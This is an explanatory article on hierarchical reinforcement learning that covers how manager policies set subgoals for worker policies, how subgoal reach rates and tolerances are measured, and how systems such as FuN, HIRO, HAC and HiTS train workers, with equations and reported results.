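# How reliably workers reach their managers' subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning

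## What are managers, workers and subgoals?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several policies control one agent at different time scales. Usually there are two policies, both normally neural networks. The high-level policy, called the manager, sets an intermediate target, or subgoal, every few steps. The low-level policy, called the worker, chooses the agent's movements and learns to reach the subgoal. The workplace terms are metaphors, so a worker "obeys" when its behaviour brings about the subgoal, whether or not anything in it resembles understanding an order.

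The running example is a simulated four-legged robot, which researchers call the ant, in a maze. It comes from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a system named HIRO and tested it in a corridor shaped like the symbol ⊃. The ant starts at one end of the corridor, at (0, 0), and has to reach the other end, at (0, 16). The target is 16 units away in a straight line, but a wall blocks the way, so the ant has to walk about 48 units, going right, up, and then back to the left. It has 500 time steps to get there, each lasting about a tenth of a second of simulated time.

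### The basic vocabulary

A *state* is what the agent observes at a given step. For the ant, this is its position, joint angles and velocities, the time, and the target's location. An *action* is what the agent does in response, which for the ant is applying a set of torques to its joints. A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. After every action, the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and the agent moves to a new state.

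In the maze, the reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target. That distance is 16 at the start and nearly 23 at the first corner of the corridor, so an ant on the right route gets worse and worse rewards for the first third of the way. An agent that looked only at the next reward would press against the wall instead of following the corridor.

What a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises is therefore the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

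$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With the same γ over a whole ant episode, a reward of 1 at step 500 is worth only 0.0066 at the start.

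A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state under a policy. The Q-function gives the expected return for taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Many of the algorithms in this field learn an estimate of Q and adjust the policy to favour actions with higher estimates. They update the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards through the states one step at a time.

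### A policy that takes a goal as input

An ordinary policy is trained for a single purpose, which its reward fixes. A worker has to reach the different places its manager chooses, so it uses a *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(a | s, g), which takes a goal g as input along with the state s. An ant in the same spot should produce different torques when g is to its left than when g is ahead.

The environment does not supply a reward for reaching subgoals, so the worker receives an *intrinsic reward* for approaching its subgoal, separate from the task reward. In HIRO, this is minus the distance between the state the worker has just reached and the state the manager set as the subgoal. (HIRO's subgoals specify the ant's height and the pose of its torso and limbs as well as its position, but the running example needs only position.) The manager receives the reward from the maze. The intrinsic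 reward gives the worker a usable signal from the first step of training, long before the ant has come near the end of the corridor.

A stricter reward gives the worker −1 at every step until the ant is within some tolerance ε of the subgoal, and 0 from then on. This reward matches the objective exactly, but an untrained ant rarely reaches the subgoal, so almost every attempt returns the same string of −1s and the worker has nothing to learn from.

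The standard remedy depends on how an algorithm stores its experience. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from data collected by the current policy, then discards it after the update. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from data collected by an older version of the policy or by a different policy. It stores past steps in a *replay buffer*, a large memory of records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), and trains on random samples from it. Off-policy training learns far more from each step. Nachum and colleagues estimate that HIRO needs a few million steps, which they equate to a few days of real time on a robot.

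An agent with a replay buffer can learn from failed attempts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player who misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been a little further to the right. Hindsight experience replay stores each step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it achieved, and recomputes the reward for the second copy. If the manager sends the ant to (8, 0) and it ends up at (3, 2) instead, the buffer also records the trip as a successful attempt to reach (3, 2). This is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent picks, and the same torques would have moved the ant to the same place under any goal. The method requires an off-policy algorithm because the agent was not pursuing (3, 2) when it collected the data.

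Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem in which the agent must turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 until the strings match. A standard deep Q-learning algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with hindsight replay. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, counting a trial as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal (20 cm for the puck). The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay, but none without it. The best goals for the second copy were ones the agent reached later in the same episode.

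When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the strict reward with one based on distance, the arm failed at every task, with or without hindsight replay. One explanation they offer is that a distance reward optimises something other than the success condition, which is whether the object is inside the radius at the end. HIRO's worker does learn from a distance reward, and walking is a different problem from handling objects, so the failure does not carry over directly. Still, rewarding a worker for being near its subgoal is not quite the same as rewarding it for getting there. In a separate experiment, Nachum and colleagues relabelled their worker's experience with randomly sampled goals, and training started faster but levelled off early. They guess that the worker now had to learn to reach almost any conceivable goal, when its manager only set some of them.

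### Two time scales

The manager chooses a subgoal every c steps, and the worker chooses an action at every step. For example, with c = 10, the manager might choose the position (6, 0) as the subgoal at step 0, when the ant is at (0, 0). For ten steps, the worker reads the state and the subgoal and sets the torques. At step 10, the manager chooses the next subgoal based on where the ant is now, even if it has only reached (4, 1).

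The worker gets ten records to learn from in those ten steps, while the manager gets one, which contains the state at step 0, the subgoal it chose, the sum of the ten rewards from the maze, and the state at step 10. The manager therefore makes 50 decisions in an episode of 500 steps.

Having fewer decisions to make reduces the effect of discounting on the manager. HIRO uses γ = 0.99 at both levels, so a reward 50 decisions away keeps about 60% of its weight, while one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. The manager also has to trace a good outcome back through only a tenth as many decisions to learn which early choice led to it. Exploration improves too, because random subgoals take the ant to different parts of the maze if the worker can reach them, whereas random torques make it twitch on the spot. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues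 (2025), describes how options can likewise reduce hundreds of steps to a handful of decisions. Options are sub-policies that the manager selects instead of giving the worker a target. In HIRO's tests, a single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on the ant tasks.

Klissarov and colleagues caution that an agent restricted to a fixed set of sub-policies may be unable to express the best solution, and that dividing the task poorly can make learning slower than having no hierarchy at all.

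The manager's action is to set a target position, which has no effect until the worker moves. If the worker reliably covers four units when the target is six units away, then (6, 0) in practice means roughly (4, 0), and the manager can learn to compensate. This is harder while the worker is still learning, because the same subgoal leads to different places as training proceeds, and the manager's earlier data become misleading. The literature calls this non-stationarity.

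### Where the idea came from

Dayan and Hinton described the scheme in 1993, before deep learning, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled it on a feudal estate, in which every manager has absolute power over the level below and answers to the level above. They tested it in a maze on a 32 by 32 grid. They divided the grid into quarters, divided each quarter the same way, and so on, and gave each region at each level its own manager. A manager in the middle of the chain could issue five commands: go north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or search for the goal inside the current one. Each level learned by ordinary Q-learning, with the command from above as part of its state.

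Dayan and Hinton used two principles, and the first, *reward hiding*, matters more here. Under it, a manager must reward the level below for carrying out a command, whether or not doing so served the manager's own purpose. A subordinate that achieves its subgoal is rewarded even if the subgoal was a mistake, while one that misses its subgoal gets nothing, even if it happens to solve the whole task.

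Early in training, the ant's manager might name a spot right against the wall, on the side facing the target. This is a bad subgoal because the ant cannot get through the wall, but a worker that walks there and stays still gets the highest intrinsic reward available. A worker that instead ran the length of the corridor to the target would score worse, because it would be further from the named spot. Training changes the worker's parameters only to increase intrinsic reward, so the worker is not trained to reach the end of the maze for its own sake. If it also received the maze's reward, it would sometimes get more reward by overriding a bad subgoal, and where the ant went would depend partly on the command and partly on the worker's own estimate of what the task needs. That might help the ant solve mazes, but it would make the ant harder to steer by naming positions.

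Dayan and Hinton point out that reward hiding also lets the lower levels become competent at their own jobs before the system has solved the task even once. Reward hiding determines what the worker is trained to do, but it doesn't guarantee success. A worker may still fail because the subgoal is too far away to reach in the time allowed, or because the worker has never been in that part of the maze.

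The second principle, *information hiding*, limits what each level observes. A manager observes the world only at the level of detail of its own commands, and a subordinate is not given its manager's orders. The manager only needs to learn whether its command succeeded and at what cost. This keeps each level's problem small, but Dayan and Hinton worried that it could make the problem insoluble, since what happens next may depend on details that the coarse view leaves out. HIRO keeps reward hiding but hides much less information, since its manager observes the same state as its worker.

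The feudal system was slower than plain Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves while the lower levels were not yet carrying out the upper levels' commands. It then overtook Q-learning by a wide margin. The same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. (They had made little effort to tune the learning settings, and advise care in reading the curves.) By the end, the lower levels could also carry out large moves that the route to the goal never used, such as crossing from one particular quarter of the maze to the one east of it, so a manager could send a worker somewhere new. But each worker has to master every command, useful or not, which Dayan and Hinton acknowledge is the system's main inefficiency.

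They also had each manager update its estimates only when the levels below had done as it ordered, so that it learned "from the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". Obedience is easy to check in a grid, because the agent has either entered the region to the east or it hasn't. It is harder to judge in continuous space, where an ant may stop a little short of the point it was told to reach.

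A worker is a trained agent that takes its goals from something else. In HIRO the goals come from a manager network trained alongside the worker, but they could come from elsewhere, and Klissarov and colleagues mention large language models as one possible source. Success at the task is a poor guide to how well a worker follows its goals. HIRO's ant finished within 5 units of the target in 99% of evaluation episodes, averaged over ten training runs. Its manager can set subgoals up to 10 units away along each axis, but it makes 50 decisions during a walk of 48 units, so the ant needs to advance only about one unit per decision to arrive in time. The ant could therefore fall nine units short of every subgoal and still get the same score.

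## When does a subgoal count as reached, and how is that measured?

*Subgoal fidelity* is how closely, and how often, the worker achieves the subgoals it receives. A task score would not show that a simulated ant stopped nine units short of every subgoal. Measuring fidelity requires comparing where the ant went with where its manager sent it, and deciding how close is close enough.

### The reach rate

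The most direct measure of fidelity is the *reach rate*, the share of subgoals that the worker attains within a set tolerance and a set deadline. If the manager sets a subgoal g at step t, then

$$\text{reach rate} = \Pr\left[\min_{1 \le i \le c} D\big(\psi(s_{t+i}),\, g\big) \le \epsilon\right]$$

ψ keeps only the parts of the state that the subgoal specifies. If the subgoal is a position, ψ discards the ant's joint angles and velocities. D is a distance, ε is the tolerance, and c is the deadline, usually the number of steps until the manager's next decision. The probability is over the situations in which the manager sets a subgoal and any randomness in the worker and the environment.

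The researcher chooses each part of this definition, and a different choice, most obviously of the tolerance, can turn a miss into a hit. HIRO's ant solves the maze if it finishes within 5 units of the target. If subgoals had the same tolerance, a subgoal 4 units away would count as reached even if the ant never moved. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) introduced HAC, a system that checks every subgoal against a threshold, but they describe the thresholds only as "hand-crafted".

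The deadline also varies. HAC allows 10 attempts at each subgoal in robot tasks when the hierarchy has three levels, and generally 20 to 30 when it has two. It stops as soon as the agent is within tolerance, so an ant that runs through the right spot at full speed has reached its subgoal. HIRO's manager sets a target state for the end of the interval, so the same ant misses its subgoal if it keeps running.

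Whether a subgoal counts as reached also depends on the distance measure. If an ant is off by 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other, its distance from the subgoal is 5 units in a straight line, 7 if the two errors are added together, and 4 if only the larger error counts. With a tolerance of 4.5, the ant has reached the subgoal only under the last measure.

Whether a subgoal counts as reached depends partly on which dimensions are compared. *MGHRL* (2019), a method tested on simulated robots, compares only the gripper's position with the subgoal, so the posture of the rest of the arm makes no difference. In *HRL4IN* (2019), a method for mobile robots with an arm, the manager also selects which dimensions count for each subgoal. HAC is stricter, and so is HiTS (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021), in which the manager sets a time of arrival as well as a target state. Both count a subgoal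 as reached only when every dimension is within its tolerance, as *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Suppose a subgoal has ten dimensions, and the worker gets each of them within tolerance 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

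so a worker that is very good at every single dimension still misses four subgoals in ten. To reach 95% of its subgoals, it would need to get each dimension right about 99.5% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, since a robot that has fallen over has most of its joints in the wrong place at once. If all the errors coincided, the reach rate would be 95%, and if no two ever did, it would be 50%. In any case, a reach rate for an ant's full pose is not comparable with one for its position on the floor.

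Finally, the reach rate depends on where the subgoals come from. If the manager always chose the ant's current position as the subgoal, the worker would have a perfect reach rate, but the ant would never leave the start. Bortkiewicz and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in systems like HAC, which penalise the manager for some of the subgoals its worker misses. If the penalty is too large relative to the task reward, the manager learns to set easy subgoals that make no progress on the task. A high reach rate on the manager's own subgoals may therefore be due as much to easy subgoals as to a capable worker.

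### Measures that give credit for a miss

The reach rate treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. The *final distance*, meaning the distance left at the deadline, tells them apart and needs no tolerance. But it penalises a worker for receiving ambitious subgoals. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, correct for this by dividing the final distance by the initial distance:

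$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{D(\psi(s_{t+c}),\, g)}{D(\psi(s_t),\, g)}$$

One measure divides the worker's final distance from its subgoal by its starting distance. A ratio of 0 means the worker reached the subgoal exactly, 1 means it made no net progress, and anything above 1 means it ended up further away than it began. In one example, a worker starts 10 units from its subgoal and finishes 3 away, while another starts 5 away and finishes 2 away. Their ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, so the first did better by this measure, even though the second finished closer. With a tolerance of 2.5 units, only the second would count as having reached its subgoal.

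*Progress* can also be a difference. In *HRL4IN*, the worker's reward at each step is the drop in distance since the step before. Added up over a whole attempt, without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} (D_i - D_{i+1}) = D_0 - D_T$$

This gives Luo and colleagues' first worker 7 units of progress and the second 3. HIRO instead penalizes the worker for its remaining distance at every step, so a worker that arrives early and stays there gets a higher total reward than one that arrives at the last moment.

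Progress measures are useful for subgoals that the worker never reaches, but they have the same faults as the distance they use. If the manager set the far end of the ⊃-shaped corridor as the subgoal, an ant on the correct route would have a ratio of about 1.4 at the first corner, which is worse than if it had stood still. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes a method whose worker follows a path of waypoints on a graph. When the worker fails, the method treats the last waypoint the worker reached within tolerance as the place it got to. Waypoints can follow the bends of a corridor, so counting the ones reached would give the ant credit for going the right way.

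Another measure is the *time to reach* the subgoal, which separates a fast worker from a slow one when both have the same reach rate. HAC trains its worker to reduce this time by giving it a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Reporting an average time requires a rule for failed attempts, because averaging over successes alone would make a worker that reaches only the nearest subgoals look better than it is. A shorter time isn't always better, since the manager in HiTS may need the worker to arrive at a particular moment, in which case arriving early also counts as a miss.

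Some managers set a direction as the subgoal instead of a location. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) score the worker by the cosine of the angle between the direction the manager commanded and the direction in which the state changed. The score is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A score of 0.9 means the worker was about 26 degrees off. The score does not depend on how far the worker moved. They chose directions because it is more feasible for a worker to shift the state in a given direction than to reach an arbitrary location.

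These measures can put the same workers in a different order. Imagine three workers that each control an ant at (0, 0), and a manager that sends each of them to (6, 0) ten times, with a tolerance of 1 unit. Worker A always walks in a straight line to (6, 1.2). Worker B gets to (5.5, 0) seven times and falls over at the start the other three times. Worker C always shuffles in exactly the right direction but covers only one unit. (Counting a fall as a cosine of 0 is a convention, since an ant that has not moved has no direction.)

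| Worker | Reach rate | Mean final distance | Mean final ÷ initial distance | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| B | 70% | 2.15 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| C | 0% | 5.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

At a tolerance of 1 unit, B has the best reach rate, A the best final distance and ratio, and C the best cosine. Raising the tolerance to 1.5 units increases A's reach rate from 0% to 100% and leaves B's at 70%, so the ranking by reach rate depends on the tolerance.

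### What the tolerance does to training

In systems that reward the worker only for hitting its subgoal, the tolerance also determines when the worker is rewarded during training. Almost every attempt fails if the tolerance is too tight, while a tolerance that is too loose gives full reward for imprecise control, so the manager cannot position the worker precisely enough to solve the task. Bortkiewicz and colleagues, who call the tolerance the "subgoal required distance", measured its effect.

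They ran HAC and HiTS in four simulated environments, with the designers' tuned tolerances multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In Drawbridge, a ship that cannot brake has to pass a bridge as it opens. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright. In Platforms, it climbs to an upper level using two moving platforms, one of which it must start with a button at the right moment. In UR5Reacher, a robot arm has to move to a given location. The figures below are task success rates in per cent, averaged over the last tenth of training, with standard deviations across runs.

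| Fixed tolerance | × 4 | × 2 | × 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge, HAC | 0.4 ± 1.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 10.8 ± 6.7 | 60.1 ± 30.4 | 97.5 ± 1.7 |
| Drawbridge, HiTS | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.0 |
| Pendulum, HAC | 64.9 ± 23.9 | 77.1 ± 13.6 | 66.0 ± 15.0 | 73.3 ± 11.5 | 47.3 ± 33.3 |
| Pendulum, HiTS | 70.8 ± 7.3 | 84.6 ± 7.9 | 90.2 ± 2.0 | 91.7 ± 0.4 | 81.2 ± 10.9 |
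| Platforms, HAC | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 6.0 ± 8.5 | 43.5 ± 29.2 | 27.6 ± 17.5 | 37.0 ± 36.3 |
| Platforms, HiTS | 14.3 ± 35.0 | 66.7 ± 47.1 | 85.7 ± 35.0 | 75.8 ± 24.2 | 66.8 ± 46.4 |
| UR5Reacher, HAC | 90.1 ± 23.8 | 99.5 ± 0.7 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.0 |
| UR5Reacher, HiTS | 93.1 ± 3.0 | 99.1 ± 1.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

Widening the subgoal tolerance alone takes HAC from solving Drawbridge almost every time to almost never. It does not affect HiTS on that task, but on Platforms, HiTS's success rate falls from 85.7% to 14.3% when the tolerance is four times too wide. On the robot arm task, widening the tolerance has little effect on either algorithm.

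The results vary a lot around their averages. A mean of 85.7 with a standard deviation of 35.0 would result from six runs that always succeeded and one that never did, though this does not fit the caption, which gives five runs per entry. With this much variation, small differences in the Platforms rows mean very little.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tightened the tolerance for the robot arm task itself, which is separate from the subgoal tolerance, by factors of 4 and 10. Both systems performed worse, and HAC declined more than HiTS. The paper shows these results as learning curves without giving numbers in the text, and the test did not include the other three environments.

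### A tolerance that follows the worker

Their remedy is to let the tolerance depend on recent performance. Each time the manager's subgoal expires, the program stores the error in every dimension of the subgoal. It keeps the latest 1,000 of these and sets the tolerance in dimension j to a quantile of them:

$$\epsilon_j = Q_q\big(\{|d_j| : d \in B\}\big)$$

B is the buffer of recent errors, and q is 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. With q = 0.25, the tolerance is set so that a quarter of the worker's recent errors were below it. Until the buffer is full, the program uses a fixed starting value. An untrained worker makes large errors, so it gets a wide tolerance and some early successes. The tolerance narrows as the errors shrink.

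The quantile applies to each dimension separately, so the share of subgoals that the worker reaches in every dimension is normally well below q. With ten independent dimensions and q = 0.5, that share would be about one in a thousand. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the best quantile depends critically on the number of dimensions.

The table shows task success with the designers' tolerances as the starting value. It leaves out HiTS on UR5Reacher, which succeeded every time in all four settings.

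| Starting tolerance × 1 | Fixed | q = 0.1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge, HAC | 10.8 ± 6.7 | 98.5 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 21.6 | 2.4 ± 3.9 |
| Drawbridge, HiTS | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.0 |
| Pendulum, HAC | 66.0 ± 15.0 | 58.6 ± 27.0 | 80.0 ± 7.1 | 57.4 ± 27.6 |
| Pendulum, HiTS | 90.2 ± 2.0 | 91.1 ± 3.6 | 89.3 ± 5.7 | 85.4 ± 8.1 |
| Platforms, HAC | 43.5 ± 29.2 | 4.1 ± 6.8 | 45.1 ± 39.9 | 35.1 ± 18.2 |
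| Platforms, HiTS | 85.7 ± 35.0 | 67.4 ± 34.5 | 61.6 ± 41.1 | 75.7 ± 22.8 |
| UR5Reacher, HAC | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |

Bortkiewicz and colleagues claim higher results in seven of the eight combinations. If we take the best of the three quantiles for each combination, their results include five gains, two ties and one loss. Three of the gains are smaller than two percentage points, and the two substantial ones are for HAC, on Drawbridge and Pendulum. They also write that HAC cannot solve Drawbridge without the adaptive rule, but HAC solved it 97.5% of the time with a fixed tolerance a quarter of the original size.

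The rule looks much better when the starting tolerance is too wide. With a starting tolerance four times too wide, the rule beat the fixed tolerance at all three quantiles in seven of the eight combinations. HiTS on Platforms rose from 14.3% to between 64.2% and 93.9%, depending on the quantile, and HAC on Drawbridge rose from 0.4% to between 19.9% and 92.6%. The exception was HiTS on Drawbridge, which had been perfect and got slightly worse. But when the starting tolerance was a quarter of the original, HAC did worse with the rule than without it on both Drawbridge and Pendulum, at all three quantiles.

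The rule still needs tuning. No single quantile was best everywhere, and the starting tolerance had lasting effects even though the program drops it once the buffer is full. With q = 0.5, HAC's success on Pendulum ranged from 18.5% to 82.8% depending on the starting tolerance. Buffer length also matters. HiTS solved Platforms 99.3% of the time when the rule used the last 50 errors, compared with 64.0% for 500 and 75.7% for 1,000. HAC's success showed no consistent pattern as buffer length changed.

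With an adaptive tolerance, the reach rate does not show a worker's progress. Suppose that a subgoal has one dimension and q is 0.25. Early in training, a quarter of the errors are below 4 units, so the tolerance is 4. Later, a quarter are below 0.5 units, so the tolerance is 0.5. The worker reaches about 25% of its subgoals at both times, although it has become eight times as precise. Reach rates also can't be used to compare two workers trained under this rule, because each has its own tolerance. Comparing them requires recording their errors and counting how many fall within a single fixed tolerance.

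For the Platforms environment, Bortkiewicz and colleagues plot histograms of the straight-line distance to the subgoal when it expired, at three successive stages of training. With the adaptive rule, the distances have a lower mean and less spread for both systems, and HiTS also has fewer very large misses. The histograms are direct evidence of how closely workers reach their subgoals, but they cover only one environment, and the text gives no numbers. As Bortkiewicz and colleagues note, the errors fall during training both because the worker becomes more precise and because the manager learns what the worker can do. The histograms don't separate these two causes.

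### Which papers report a reach rate

The main papers examined here, which cover feudal networks, HIRO, HAC, Luo and colleagues' method and the adaptive tolerance, all present their main results as scores or success rates at the task rather than as how often workers reach their subgoals.

Vezhnevets and colleagues report game scores. They also plot which frames of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* best matched the manager's earlier goals, and find peaks at useful places such as a ladder and a key. The plot suggests that the manager's goals are sensible, but it doesn't include an average cosine to show how closely the worker followed them. Nachum and colleagues report reward on one task and success rates on the rest, with pictures of the poses that the manager requested during a successful run. Luo and colleagues come closer to measuring whether the worker reaches its subgoals, because they calculate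 their ratio after every subgoal and use it to train both levels. But in their results they report how often the agent finishes within 5 units of the target in mazes, or within 0.25 in tasks with a robot arm. To show how closely the worker follows its subgoals, they draw the agent's path beside them. When they swapped the distance measure or changed the deadline from 5 steps to 50, they again judged the effect by task success.

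Levy and colleagues report only how often their agents completed the task, although they could also have measured how often workers reached their subgoals. Their program already checks whether each subgoal was attained to determine when to stop. For 30% of subgoals, it also turns off the worker's random exploration to test whether the trained policy can reach the subgoal in time. Counting the successes in those tests would have given a reach rate for a fixed tolerance and deadline.

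## How do feudal networks and HIRO make the worker pursue a subgoal?

The manager and the worker are separate networks, and at the start of training the manager's output has no particular effect on what the worker does. Feudal networks (FuN), which Vezhnevets and colleagues built to play video games, and HIRO, from Nachum and colleagues, both use an intrinsic reward to train the worker to follow that output. FuN's manager gives the worker a direction, while HIRO's also gives a distance, so only HIRO's worker has a reason to stop.

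### FuN, from the screen to the action

FuN learns from images, so it has no coordinates in which to set a subgoal and has to learn a space of its own. At each step, a convolutional network turns the screen into a vector that both levels use. The manager passes this through one more layer to get *s*, its latent state, which is a list of numbers whose meaning comes entirely from training. A recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps, then outputs a vector that the program scales to length 1:

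$$g_t = \frac{\hat g_t}{\lVert \hat g_t \rVert}$$

The subgoal is therefore a pure direction in the latent space. FuN's manager outputs a new one at every step, whereas HIRO's manager sets a subgoal and leaves it in force for ten. To stop the worker's instructions from jumping about, FuN adds up the recent directions before the worker uses them:

$$w_t = \phi\Big(\sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i\Big), \qquad \pi_t = \text{softmax}(U_t w_t)$$

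Here c is 10, and φ is a learned linear map that compresses the sum to 16 numbers. The worker's recurrent network produces the matrix U, which has a row of 16 numbers for each available action. Multiplying U by w gives each action a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The map φ has no constant term, so it can't learn to output the same non-zero vector whatever the manager does. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose it for that reason, to guarantee that the manager always influences the worker's actions. Influence is a weaker property than obedience, though. If the manager reverses all its recent directions, the worker's most likely action becomes its least likely one, but the formula doesn't fix which action goes with which direction. The worker has to learn that from its intrinsic reward:

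$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{(s_t - s_{t-i}) \cdot g_{t-i}}{\lVert s_t - s_{t-i} \rVert}$$

For each of the last ten steps, the program takes the change in latent state since that step and calculates its cosine with the direction the manager gave at the time, which is a unit vector. The reward is the average of the ten cosines, so one sideways step lowers it only slightly if the worker's overall course is right.

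### How FuN's manager learns

Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained the whole network in one piece, by letting the worker's errors adjust the manager as well. They decided against it because the manager's output would then be just another internal signal, with no meaning as a direction. In FuN the manager learns only from the task reward, through an update they call the *transition policy gradient*:

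$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t \, \nabla_\theta \cos\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

A is the advantage (the agent's return minus the return the manager predicted), cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and θ is the manager's parameters. The update turns the manager's direction towards the way the latent state moved over the next ten steps if the return was higher than predicted, and away from it if the return was lower. Suppose the manager points an ant north, the ant drifts east, and the return is unexpectedly high. The next time the ant is in that situation, the manager will point a little more to the east, even though it never output east as a direction.

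The justification is to treat the manager as if it chose where the agent ends up, and not merely what the worker hears about it. An ordinary policy gradient would raise the probability of commands that led to good returns. This one raises the probability of good end states:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_t - V(s_t))\, \nabla_\theta \log p(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t)\big]$$

To use this expression, FuN needs a model of where the worker goes when given a command. Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the worker's movements scatter around the commanded direction, with probability proportional to the exponential of the cosine of the angle between the two. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve for directions. The logarithm of that probability is the cosine plus a constant, and substituting it into the expression gives the update above.

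The assumption is false at the start of training, when the worker's movements have nothing to do with its commands. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that it becomes more accurate as training continues, because the worker's reward favours exactly the movements that the model predicts. This is plausible, but they don't measure whether it happens.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" tests a variant of FuN in which the manager names an absolute point in the latent space instead of a direction, and the worker's reward is changed to match. This variant learned to some degree but scored well below the original, according to learning curves for which the text gives no figures. The paper says this was expected, partly because a direction can be useful in many different situations, as "swim up" is for a submarine that needs air. But the test compares game scores, so it only shows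 that FuN plays better with directions. A worker could follow directions more loosely than it would follow points and still score higher.

Some looser evidence suggests that the directions steer the worker. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the directions the manager gave during play, then gave the worker just one of them for an entire episode. With different directions the submarine kept to different parts of the sea, and one direction sent it up for air. Random directions, each held for 200 steps, also produced distinct paths in a simulated water maze. The worker therefore responds to its command, but the plots don't show whether the latent state moved in the commanded direction.

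### A worker with two rewards

Dayan and Hinton wanted the lower level to learn from its manager's rewards alone. FuN relaxes this. Its worker maximises a weighted sum of the return from the game and the return from following directions:

$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t$$

In the experiments, α is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each training run, and the program clips every game reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose a detour would earn the worker one point in the game but lower the worker's average cosine from 1 to 0 for three steps, and ignore discounting. With α = 0.5, the worker would lose 1.5 in intrinsic reward and gain 1 from the game, so following the manager is better. With α = 0.2, it would lose only 0.6, so it gets more reward by ignoring the manager's command.

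Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a purely feudal version, whose worker got only the intrinsic reward. It did better than the other variants they tried but worse than the full FuN, so giving the worker some task reward helps if the aim is a high score. Runs with a higher α tended to score higher on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but on other games the best α could be below 1.

However, giving FuN's worker the task reward makes the score harder to interpret. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that a low-level controller's need for the task reward calls into question what the high-level controller contributes. They also say that FuN showed no clear benefit over a plain recurrent network, which is a bit harsh. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, FuN reached up to 2,600 points, while the plain network got stuck at 400 for hundreds of millions of steps,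 although the plain network did win on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. Vezhnevets and colleagues also ran FuN's architecture without the intrinsic reward, training the manager directly from the worker's errors, and it scored much lower. The way FuN trains its subgoals therefore contributes to the score, but these experiments can't show whether the worker follows good directions or often overrides them.

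### HIRO's subgoal has a length

HIRO's manager outputs a desired change of state. If the ant is at (0, 0) and the manager outputs (6, 0), the target is six units to the east. The manager won't speak again for ten steps, so the program has to keep the command up to date as the ant moves. It does this with a fixed rule:

$$g_{t+1} = h(s_t, g_t, s_{t+1}) = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

If the ant's first step takes it to (1, 0.5), the command becomes (5, −0.5), which is the remaining displacement to the target. Adding the new command to the new position gives (6, 0) again, so the target stays in place. Without this rule, the command would stay at (6, 0) after every step, and the target would always be six units east of the ant's current position.

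The worker's reward is minus the distance that remains:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2 = -\lVert g_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Nachum and colleagues calculate this from the raw state rather than a learned representation, so it can be used from the first step of training. Like FuN's directions, HIRO's commands keep their meaning from place to place, since (6, 0) means the same movement anywhere on open floor.

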